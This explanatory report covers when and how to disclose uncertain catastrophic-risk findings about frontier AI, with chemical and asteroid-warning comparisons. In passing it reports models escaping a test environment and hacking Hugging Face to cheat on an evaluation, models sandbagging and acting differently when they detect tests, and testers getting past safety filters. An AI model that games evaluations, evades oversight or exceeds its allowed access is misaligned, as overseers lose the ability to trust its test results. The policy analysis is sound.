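# Communicating Uncertain Catastrophic-Risk Findings to Employees, Regulators and the Public

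## What is an uncertain finding about catastrophic risk?

An uncertain finding about catastrophic risk is unconfirmed evidence that a product, a line of research or a natural process could cause mass death, very large economic damage or loss of control over a powerful system. Whoever has such a finding must decide whether to share it, whom to tell first and how to word it. Chemical manufacturers, space agencies, seismologists and weather forecasters have faced that decision for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have faced it repeatedly since 2025.

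Evidence of catastrophic risk from AI comes as a test result, an incident or a forecast. A test result suggests that a model has a dangerous ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported that a model from the American developer Anthropic had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. An incident suggests that safeguards fail. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, OpenAI, another American developer, acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A forecast concerns future danger. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites a warning from Google that its Gemini models could reach a "critical capability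 level" for cybersecurity within a few months.

An incident proves that something can happen, but not how often it will. A test result includes a rate, but that rate describes only what happened in the test. A forecast gives the most time to prepare but has the least evidence behind it, usually a trend line and somebody's judgement, and trend lines in this field go out of date fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's estimate three months earlier had been 8 months. Two newer models had already exceeded what either estimate predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

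### Two sorts of doubt about one result

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is doubt about the fact or number itself, which writers can express as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence, which writers usually express as a list of caveats.

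AISI's 3 in 10 has plenty of both kinds of uncertainty. The direct kind concerns the model's true success rate on that network, assuming that the rate is fixed and the 10 attempts were independent. The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed rate and N the number of trials, and here it runs from about 2% to 58%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula misleads with small samples. In the paper's simulations, intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even at 100 trials. The formula also breaks down at the extremes. If a model fails all ten attempts, the interval shrinks to exactly zero, which wrongly implies that the task is impossible for the model.

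One replacement they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

For 3 in 10 it gives roughly 11% to 60%. For 0 in 10 it gives 0% to 28%, so a model with a clean record over ten attempts might still succeed more than a quarter of the time. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That interval is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps the earlier one, and on these counts alone nobody could say whether the newer version was better or luckier. (AISI had other grounds for thinking it better: it also completed a second simulated network that no model had finished before.)

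The indirect uncertainty comes from how the test was set up. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Another limitation could instead make the test understate the model's ability. Its performance was still improving when it reached the test's cap on computing effort, so an attacker who used more computing might do better. Ten thousand more trials would narrow the success rate to within about a percentage point but would not reduce either of these doubts.

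Caveats of this second sort are also more likely to be lost when a finding is communicated. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The intelligence assessments behind it contained warnings that some of the evidence was thin, but the public version omitted or blurred them. An official inquiry later called this a serious weakness.

### Why catastrophic risks make both worse

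An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so any estimate of their probability has to rest on an argument about how one might happen, and that argument may have missed something. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the size of the loss is also unknown. Engineers know roughly the worst that a bridge collapse can do, but the three argue that frontier AI developers have no such bound. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. Many researchers reject that view, but the point about missing bounds doesn't depend on it.

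Rare outcomes also add uncertainty because it takes many tests to show how rare they are. To show with 95% confidence that a model takes some disastrous action less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a single case. For a limit of one in a million, it needs about three million realistic runs. Testers rarely have nearly that many. AISI's estimates for long cyber tasks, for instance, rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

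Test runs are seldom realistic, because a tester can't let a model attack a real hospital to see what happens, so every test of a catastrophic ability is a proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the ways proxies go wrong: a benchmark may not measure the skill it claims to, good scores may not predict behaviour in use, and no set of tests covers every way of failing. In experiments, models have also underperformed on tests of their abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

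Recent evidence suggests that the error in safety tests doesn't run in a known direction, which makes it hard to correct for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well when they detect a test and worse afterwards. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points on a test of whether models respect warnings. The results seemed to depend heavily on what the model's written reasoning identified as the purpose of the test. Attempts with the right guess succeeded 61.3% of the time, and attempts in which the model thought it was being tested on resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the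 time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tests and real cases were only approximately matched and six models is a small sample. But since a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, the result can't be treated as a safe upper or lower estimate of how the model will behave.

Developers mostly express these uncertainties in words instead of numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its tests have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues ends its developer did not intend. If the tests did miss misalignment this severe and pervasive, the company rates catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Both judgments express direct uncertainty. The report covers indirect uncertainty in a separate list of limitations, including that models may detect tests more often than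 Anthropic believes.

### Thresholds, safety policies and system cards

Developers use safety policies and system cards to turn such evidence into decisions. A safety policy, often called a frontier safety framework, sets out in advance which dangers the company will test for and what it will do about them. It names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A system card is the report the company publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders usually learn from it which thresholds the company thinks the model has crossed.

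OpenAI's levels, for example, include High and Critical. OpenAI rates its model GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, according to the model's November 2026 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Other companies use other levels. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' policies differ in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one, so readers can't assume that "High" means the same thing at different companies.

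A threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, even when the evidence supports only a range such as 11% to 60%. Collman and colleagues think that the policies they examined, which date from December 2023 to March 2025, hide this step. Tests establish a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum. Yet Google DeepMind's policy referred to models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it should have said models that the company assesses to pose such risks. This criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's 2026 list of limitations includes the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Some developers now also make precautionary designations, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because tests can't rule it out. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in August 2026 when it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

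### What the developer knows and others don't

A developer knows what data it trained on, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. It can also use models that nobody outside the company has seen. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly use such models for AI research, including work on their next systems. California's law SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. They note that neither specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically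 dangerous model before any official knew that it existed.

The gap distorts even well-informed public argument. After Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in April 2026, sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the same benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, explains part of the dispute. Some of those benchmark results came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, so some of the sceptics were right about the version they were judging. Anthropic had given its partners a stronger version, which Epoch AI put about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

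Better information doesn't make the developer a neutral reporter. It has reasons to speak early. Charnock and colleagues mention the wish to look "best in class" on safety and to earn the trust of governments, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable also tells customers that it is capable. The reasons to speak late are at least as strong. Disclosure can hand competitors a research plan, push them to speed up their own work, or bring in regulators. A company that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The sums are now very large: Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. (Their employer, the Center for AI Safety, led a public protest against the company the day before.)

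Selective speech is probably the most common result, since it satisfies both sets of reasons. A company can talk freely about danger in general while saying little about a particular model. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer notes that both companies were warning during the same period that dangerous capabilities were close. A company's tone can also change. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has collected statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that range from "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to "impressive but manageable" in 2025. These examples don't show that any given warning is false, but they do mean that listeners have to ask why the company is speaking now and what it has left out.

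Promises to tell governments leave room for the same discretion. Under its policy, Google DeepMind will "aim to" share relevant information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that commitment half marks because it is vague.

### What each audience can do with a finding

A finding is worth telling to someone who can act on it, and employees, regulators and the public can do quite different things.

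Employees are closest to the finding, and they can stop a training run, restrict what a model can access, repeat a doubtful test the same afternoon or refuse to continue. They can also object within the company and, if that fails, outside it. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some insiders wanted new training to stop. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they described. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats the report's claim that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, which is the sort of fact that only employees are in a position to know.

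Regulators are further from the work than employees but have powers that no employee has. They can investigate, demand documents, compel a company to change course and coordinate between companies that would not otherwise talk to each other. They can also use technical detail that would be dangerous or useless in public. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of the filters that guard their models. The testers found ways to get past the filters and used what they found to help strengthen them.

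People can protect themselves and judge policy, but they can't halt a training run or inspect a filter. After the Mythos Preview test, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to what and keep good logs. A hospital can follow this advice without knowing how the simulated attack worked, or whether the true success rate is 11% or 60%. To judge policy, however, people need to know enough about the danger and the doubt to decide whether the company or the government is handling it well. After the Axios report, IBTimes UK quoted Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, as saying that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

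### Warning too late and warning wrongly

Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or harmful, but the harm they want to prevent may come first if they wait for better evidence. An organisation with a preliminary finding faces the same dilemma one step earlier, because it may warn too late or warn of a danger that doesn't exist.

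The second error is hard to recognise even afterwards, because a warning that people act on in time can look much like a false alarm. Sceptics of the Mythos warning also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without any cyber catastrophe. That could mean the danger was never great, or that precautions reduced it. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and committed more than $100 million to an effort to fix vulnerable software.

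An organisation that requires stronger evidence before issuing a warning will raise fewer false alarms but will warn people too late more often. Better tests would reduce both errors, but they take time, and no one is warned while they are being done.

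## When is the evidence strong enough to disclose?

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how much harm would come from staying silent about a real danger and how much from warning about an imaginary one. If silence would do far more harm, fairly weak evidence is enough. The required strength can be expressed as a number using a short calculation from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

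Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that a warning now would avert if it is, and C the cost of the warning if it is a false alarm. Silence is the baseline and scores zero. A warning gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)C.

That is above zero, and the organisation should disclose, when

p > C/(B + C).

Take B = 100 and C = 2, in any unit. The bar is 2/102, or about 2%. In money, this could be a warning that would avert a $1 billion loss and would cost $20 million if it were wrong. (A loss of $1 billion in a single incident is one of the markers of severe harm in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The other is more than 50 deaths.)

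Most warnings that an organisation issues near this rule's threshold will be false alarms. Out of 51 warnings issued at a probability of exactly 2/102, it should expect one real danger and 50 false alarms. Each false alarm causes a loss of 2, for a total of 100, which equals the loss that the one true warning prevents. So a long run of false alarms doesn't show that the threshold was too low.

### A different bar for each audience

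A public warning can frighten customers, move share prices and lead defenders to work on a problem that doesn't exist. A confidential notice to a regulator does much less of this. If the harm from a mistaken notice is 0.2, the probability needed to justify sending one falls to 0.2/100.2, or about 0.2%. A finding with a 1% chance of being real should then go to the regulator but not yet to the public.

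That comparison favors notifying the regulator, because it assumes a private notice averts as much harm as a public one. A regulator can order a company to stop, but it can't update every hospital's software. Private notices also leak. The table uses illustrative inputs to show how much the evidence needed for disclosure changes when these assumptions change.

| Notice | Harm averted (B) | Cost if wrong (C) | Bar |
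| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public warning | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Confidential notice to a regulator | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Confidential notice that averts only half the harm | 50 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Confidential notice with a 1-in-20 chance of a leak that costs 2 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Public warning after a regulator has already averted half the harm | 50 | 2 | 3.8% |

In every version, telling the regulator requires much less evidence than telling the public. Telling the employees who run the test requires even less. Telling them takes perhaps an afternoon's work, so almost any serious suspicion is enough.

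### When a week's wait pays

Suppose the finding is already above the bar, but a better test will be ready in a week. Waiting might spare everyone a false alarm. It also gives up whatever harm the warning could have averted during that week. Call that loss d, and assume for now that the test is perfect. Waiting is the better choice when

pd < (1 − p)C,

which means that the expected loss from delay is smaller than the expected cost of a false alarm.

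With p at 5% and C at 2, waiting a week is better as long as less than 38 of the 100 units of harm become unavoidable in that time. With p at 30%, the limit drops to about 4.7, so the stronger the evidence, the less reason there is to wait for more. Delaying a confidential notice is also harder to justify, because a false alarm would do so little harm. With p at 5% and C at 0.2, the limit is 3.8.

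A test that misses too many real dangers may not be worth waiting for. Take the 5% finding again, with a test that misses 40% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. A clean result lowers the probability of danger only to about 2.3%, which is still above the 2% bar, so the organisation should warn whatever the test shows. If the test misses only 10% of real dangers, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6%, and a short wait may be worthwhile. Before an AI developer delays a warning, it should ask whether a clean result would change its decision to warn. Often it would not, because models sometimes underperform on tests of their abilities.

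The size of d depends mostly on who can use the model and whether it is connected to the internet. A model that a few engineers use on an isolated network can do little harm in a week. A model that millions of people can already use, or that is running inside the company with internet access, could do much more in that time.

### Where the calculation breaks down

B and C are guesses, and the bar depends on their ratio. If B is 10 instead of 100, the 2% bar becomes 17%. If B is 1,000, it becomes 0.2%. Two careful analysts could easily disagree by that much about a kind of disaster that has never happened. The probability is usually a guess as well. Collman and colleagues examined five developers' safety policies and complain that none provided for assigning probabilities to risks. They want companies to publish a number even when it is a guess, and they point out that NASA often publishes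 both its estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. A guessed number can look more reliable than it is, but publishing it lets outsiders see which input to dispute.

Very large values of B cause a different problem. If the possible loss is human extinction, B might be ten million on the same scale, and the threshold drops to 0.00002%. Almost every odd test result would then justify a public warning. The formula considers each warning separately, but people who have heard fifty false alarms may ignore the next one, though how much they do so is an empirical question. If they do, each warning reduces the value of later ones, and C is larger than it would be for a single warning considered alone.

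Disclosure can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If attackers learn of a real weakness from an announcement and do 90 units of damage, the net benefit of the warning falls from 100 to 10, and the probability needed to justify disclosure rises to 17%. If the damage exceeds the benefit, no probability is high enough. This risk is a reason to remove detail or choose a smaller audience, and only sometimes a reason to say nothing.

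The last difficulty is that a false alarm about a company's product mostly hurts the company, while a true one mostly benefits strangers. Suppose the company would suffer only 3 of the 100 units of harm. If it counts only its own losses, it will disclose when p exceeds 2/5, or 40%, although the right threshold for everyone together is 2%. Good intentions may narrow that gap, but a legal duty to disclose is more dependable.

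### Chemicals: reporting before proof

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act creates such a duty for anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, they must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless they know the agency already has it. Failure to report can bring a civil penalty or criminal prosecution.

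EPA first proposed a lower standard in a 1977 draft, which would have covered information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Many commenters doubted that the law gave the agency the power to demand so much, and EPA's *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978) dropped that wording. The agency still required companies to report once the evidence reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, which it said typically happens before there is conclusive proof.

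Under the guidance EPA reissued in 2003, the evidence should reliably tie the harmful effect to the chemical, but it need not settle how large the risk is. Preliminary results from unfinished studies count where appropriate. In *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of answers to common questions, EPA adds that a company shouldn't withhold an animal result because it doubts the relevance to humans.

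The required probability also falls as the harm gets worse, much as it does in the formula. EPA defines a substantial risk by the seriousness of the effect together with the fact or probability of its occurrence. For cancer, birth defects or death, it requires almost no evidence of exposure beyond the chemical being on the market. For acute poisoning, the rule depends on the oral dose that kills half the test animals. If that dose is below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the company should report the result without considering exposure. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the decision depends on actual or potential exposure. Above 500, the result isn't reportable.

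Under the guidance, companies may not consider a chemical's economic benefits or the costs of restricting it when deciding whether a risk is substantial. A company therefore can't use those factors to justify waiting for 40%.

The guidance set a deadline of 15 working days until 2003 and has since allowed 30 calendar days. Companies must report emergencies that contaminate the environment by telephone immediately, and new information after the first notice has its own 30-day deadline. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* gives a limit of 90 days for contamination that isn't an emergency. AI laws set different deadlines. EPA estimated that a first notice takes 27 hours of work on average and a follow-up takes 5. This small workload helps to justify a low bar for reporting. A mistaken notice can have larger consequences, though, because EPA puts notices in a public file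 unless the company claims confidentiality, and it may release health and safety data even then.

A company that isn't sure whether its evidence meets the legal standard for reporting can send the agency a voluntary notice labelled "For Your Information". The agency can therefore also receive findings that the law doesn't require companies to report.

The legal test was still hard to apply after nearly four decades. Companies have a duty to report, but the guidance isn't binding. EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015) describes a dispute between EPA and the manufacturer Elementis over whether the company had to report a study it held on hexavalent chromium. EPA's appeals board ruled that it did not, because the agency's guidance had told industry that EPA was already adequately informed about such effects.

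The DuPont case exposed a bigger weakness. DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon. *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* reports EPA's claim that the company had information about the chemical's risks as early as 1981 and did not pass it on. EPA filed two complaints in 2004 and announced a settlement on 14 December 2005 (EPA, 2005). DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, then the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained under an environmental law, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e), according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company admitted no liability, so EPA's account of what it knew remains an allegation.

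If EPA's date is right, DuPont missed a 15-working-day deadline by more than twenty years. A lower threshold for reporting would have made no difference, because EPA couldn't enforce a duty to report evidence that it didn't know existed. Four of the eight counts concerned information that EPA obtained only after it had started proceedings. The $16.5 million settlement also gave a large manufacturer little reason to report, since it comes to about $690,000 a year over the 24 years from 1981 to 2005.

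### Asteroid 2024 YR4: a bar set in advance

The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issues a notice when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In early 2025 the public could watch the estimate for one asteroid rise above that threshold and later fall below it. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its notice two days later, when the estimate was 1.3%.

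The estimate then rose to 3.1% on 18 February, a record for an object of that size or larger. It dropped to 1.5% the next day and was 0.004% by 24 February.

An asteroid's estimated impact probability normally rises before it collapses, though this can look like a blunder. Early observations leave a long strip of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. New observations shorten the strip. While the Earth is still inside, it takes up a larger share of the strip, so the probability rises. Once the Earth falls outside, the probability drops almost to zero. If the estimates are sound, a probability that starts at 1.3% should reach 3.1% at some point in up to 42% of cases (1.3/3.1 = 0.42). Even from 3.1%, it will end at zero about 97 times in 100.

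The 2024 YR4 notice was a false alarm in that the danger didn't materialise, but it was correct. The network put the chance of impact at 1.3%, which meant that the asteroid would probably miss.

A 1% bar implies that a warning averts 99 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. That seems reasonable for a city-sized disaster eight years away, when a false alarm takes up some telescope time and causes some anxiety but nobody has to evacuate. Even with eight years left, the network had a reason not to wait for better data, because the asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint to observe until 2028. An early notice could help astronomers get time on large telescopes while they could still observe it, so part of the warning's value was that it could lead to better data.

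The same 1% threshold applies to a 10-metre rock and a 100-metre one, although the larger has about a thousand times the volume and the formula would give them very different thresholds. But with a single fixed number, nobody has to argue about B and C while the estimate is climbing, and nobody can accuse the network of picking a moment that suits it. NASA and the European Space Agency also publish running lists of objects with far smaller chances of impact, so crossing 1% triggers an alert about an object that is already publicly listed.

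AI developers have also set thresholds in advance, but they have no equivalent of orbital mechanics, which lets two groups of astronomers with the same observations calculate nearly the same probability of an impact. Two groups testing the same AI model may arrive at substantially different probabilities of harm.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August 2026 is the best-documented case of an AI developer disclosing a preliminary finding and then confirming it. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that view the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber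 capabilities* (2026).

A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against such systems from start to finish. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

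The announcement said OpenAI was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and arranging for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it. The announcement included no test scores and no probability.

OpenAI used firmer wording on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", because it refers to evidence of danger and not just a lack of evidence of safety. But OpenAI described no new test, and the same post dated its judgement that Astra "may have" critical capabilities to 7 August. The two phrases probably describe much the same evidence, so a reader who took the change as a sign of rising danger may have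 read too much into it.

The new evidence came on 1 September, when OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the work leading up to this. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led tests, it escaped a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

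This is much better evidence than a bare statement that the company couldn't rule something out. It still leaves room for judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert-led examples concern one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also chose, ran and scored the tests it described. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published when the model's release began on 3 September, repeats the Critical rating.

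Twenty-five days passed between the first announcement and the designation, which is less time than a chemical company gets to submit its first notice. By announcing on 7 August, OpenAI gave outsiders 27 days before the release began, rather than the two they would have had if it had waited until it was confident. It is less clear how much they could do with that time, since the post gave defenders nothing specific to fix. Governments and testers had more to gain, because they could ask for access while the release was still undecided.

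Acting early placed a heavy burden on OpenAI, though it is hard to separate the share due to the Astra finding. The company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, but both steps also followed the Hugging Face break-in. It put the computing power needed for its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. Most of this burden came from the safeguards rather than the announcement, so a developer that has already decided to pause work adds comparatively little to its burden by going public.

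### Earlier precautionary designations

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. It said that it had ruled the danger out for its earlier models but could not clearly do so for this one.

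OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, the company had said its models were approaching that level. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has made such designations "even in the absence of direct evidence".

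Both of the 2025 announcements came on launch day, when the decision to release had already been made, and explained why a product had extra safeguards. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra while it was still testing the model and had not settled what it would release, so outsiders had a chance, at least in principle, to influence what happened next. A precautionary designation announced a month before launch therefore serves as a warning, while one announced on launch day is mostly an explanation.

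Safeguards and warnings also have different downsides, so they need different standards of evidence. Extra safeguards on a model that turns out to be harmless waste computing power and annoy users. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A public warning about the same model uses up some of the public's attention. A company could reasonably add safeguards when the probability of harm is still too low to justify a warning, or the reverse.

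### Is "cannot rule out" too weak to inform anyone?

Critics reasonably object that the phrase sets no lower limit on the probability. A company could use it at 1% or at 90%, so readers can't tell whether the finding clears a 2% bar. Taken literally, the phrase is true of almost any danger that nobody has studied. A developer that wanted to appear responsible could easily attach it to every model.

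OpenAI came close to doing this for High, its lower cybersecurity level. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* states that the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach that level. It had some reason to, since scores on one family of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. This assumption may be sensible for preparing safeguards, but it applies to every model equally, so it gives no information about any particular one.

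How much a reader learns from "cannot rule out" depends on how often the developer says it when there is no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the next model is Critical. If the company uses the phrase for 95% of Critical models and 20% of the others, hearing it should raise the reader's estimate to 20%. If the company uses it for every Critical model and 90% of the others, the estimate should rise only to about 5.5%.

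By that measure the August statement was informative, because OpenAI had tested earlier models for the same abilities and placed them below Critical. "Cannot rule out" also has a narrower meaning in OpenAI's procedures than in ordinary speech. Under its framework, some tests serve as a screen. A model that does badly on them probably hasn't reached the threshold, while one that does well may or may not have reached it and needs further study. "Cannot rule out" then means that the model did well enough on the screening tests to need that further study.

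Outsiders may take a statement that a company can't rule out a dangerous capability to mean that the system has it. Park, in *OpenAI's Astra hit a wall its own safety system built*, wrote that the framework had flagged Astra as "possessing" critical capabilities and that OpenAI had shelved the system. OpenAI had said only that it couldn't exclude such capabilities and that it was pausing the internal work that didn't meet its new security rules. It began releasing Astra less than four weeks later. Even a rough probability in the original announcement would have made it harder to conclude that Astra definitely had the capabilities.

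The usual argument for disclosing early is that proof arrives too late to be useful. The Astra dates support this, as does the reporting duty for chemicals, which would achieve little if a company could first spend years establishing the exact size of a risk. A stricter standard of proof would require someone to demonstrate a successful attack on a real critical system, and by then the warning would be about something that had already happened.

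But the defence only rebuts a demand for proof. It doesn't show that a public warning is justified whenever safety is unproven. American chemical law sets a standard between the two, which requires some positive evidence tying the harm to the product but leaves the size of the risk open. The evidence on Astra would probably have met that standard on 7 August, because OpenAI already had strong test results for the model. A designation made without direct evidence probably would not meet it, but could still justify extra safeguards and a confidential notice, for which a chance of a few in a thousand may be enough.

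## Who should be told first, and in what stages?

A confidential notice needs less evidence than a public warning, so an organisation with a preliminary finding can tell a few people well before it tells everyone. It usually starts with the people who can stop the harm, then tells affected parties, regulators, the rest of its staff and finally the public. Under staged disclosure, each group gets an early notice and then fuller reports as evidence comes in.

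### The usual order

The people who can stop the harm should be told first because the damage grows until they act. At an AI developer, they are usually the engineers running the model, who can end a run or cut the model's internet access within minutes. Sometimes they work elsewhere, for example at the cloud company whose computers the model is using. They need to know what is happening and where, but an estimate of how bad it could get can wait.

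Affected parties should be told next, because they can protect themselves and have evidence that the organisation lacks. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has broken into a hospital's server. The developer has a record of the commands the agent sent, while the hospital has the server's logs, which may also show whether anyone else got in the same way. Neither can work out the full damage alone, so a developer that completes its investigation before calling the hospital may well misjudge it.

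Regulators usually come third because they are rarely the people who can fix a technical problem fastest. But they can force a reluctant company to act and ask other companies whether they have had the same problem. They are told earlier when the danger is to people in general, because there is no particular victim to notify. A legal deadline can also require telling them earlier.

Staff outside the response team may recognise the problem from their own work, and customers and reporters will ask them about it. But a message to several thousand employees can reach a newspaper the same day, so the organisation should have its public statement ready before it writes to staff.

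The public usually comes last because a public notice also reaches attackers and nobody can take it back. The exception is when people must act to protect themselves. If millions of users need to install an update to be safe, they should hear about it as soon as it exists.

An organisation can start telling one group before it has finished with another, so it can call the engineers, the hospital and the regulator on the same afternoon. The order matters most when there is time for only one call, or when somebody is about to learn the news from a reporter.

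### Leaks, outsiders and several governments

Each stage adds people who might leak the finding. If 20 groups know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any week, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for one week and about 20% for four weeks. The inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that an organisation shouldn't count on keeping the finding secret for a month between telling regulators and telling the public.

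Outsiders may also find the evidence independently. They then choose the order in which people are told, and the public often hears first. The organisation has to respond to a report it may not have read, while regulators and affected parties ask why they didn't hear earlier.

Several governments may have a claim to be told. A model trained in one country can run on computers in a second and break into a website in a third. If the developer tells the governments one after another, the last may hear from the first, or from the press. Sending all of them the same short notice at once avoids this, though some of the officials who receive it won't know what to do with it. The problem also arises within a single government. When an agent breaks into a government agency's website, the state is the affected party and possibly the regulator as well, and the staff who handle each role may work in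 separate offices.

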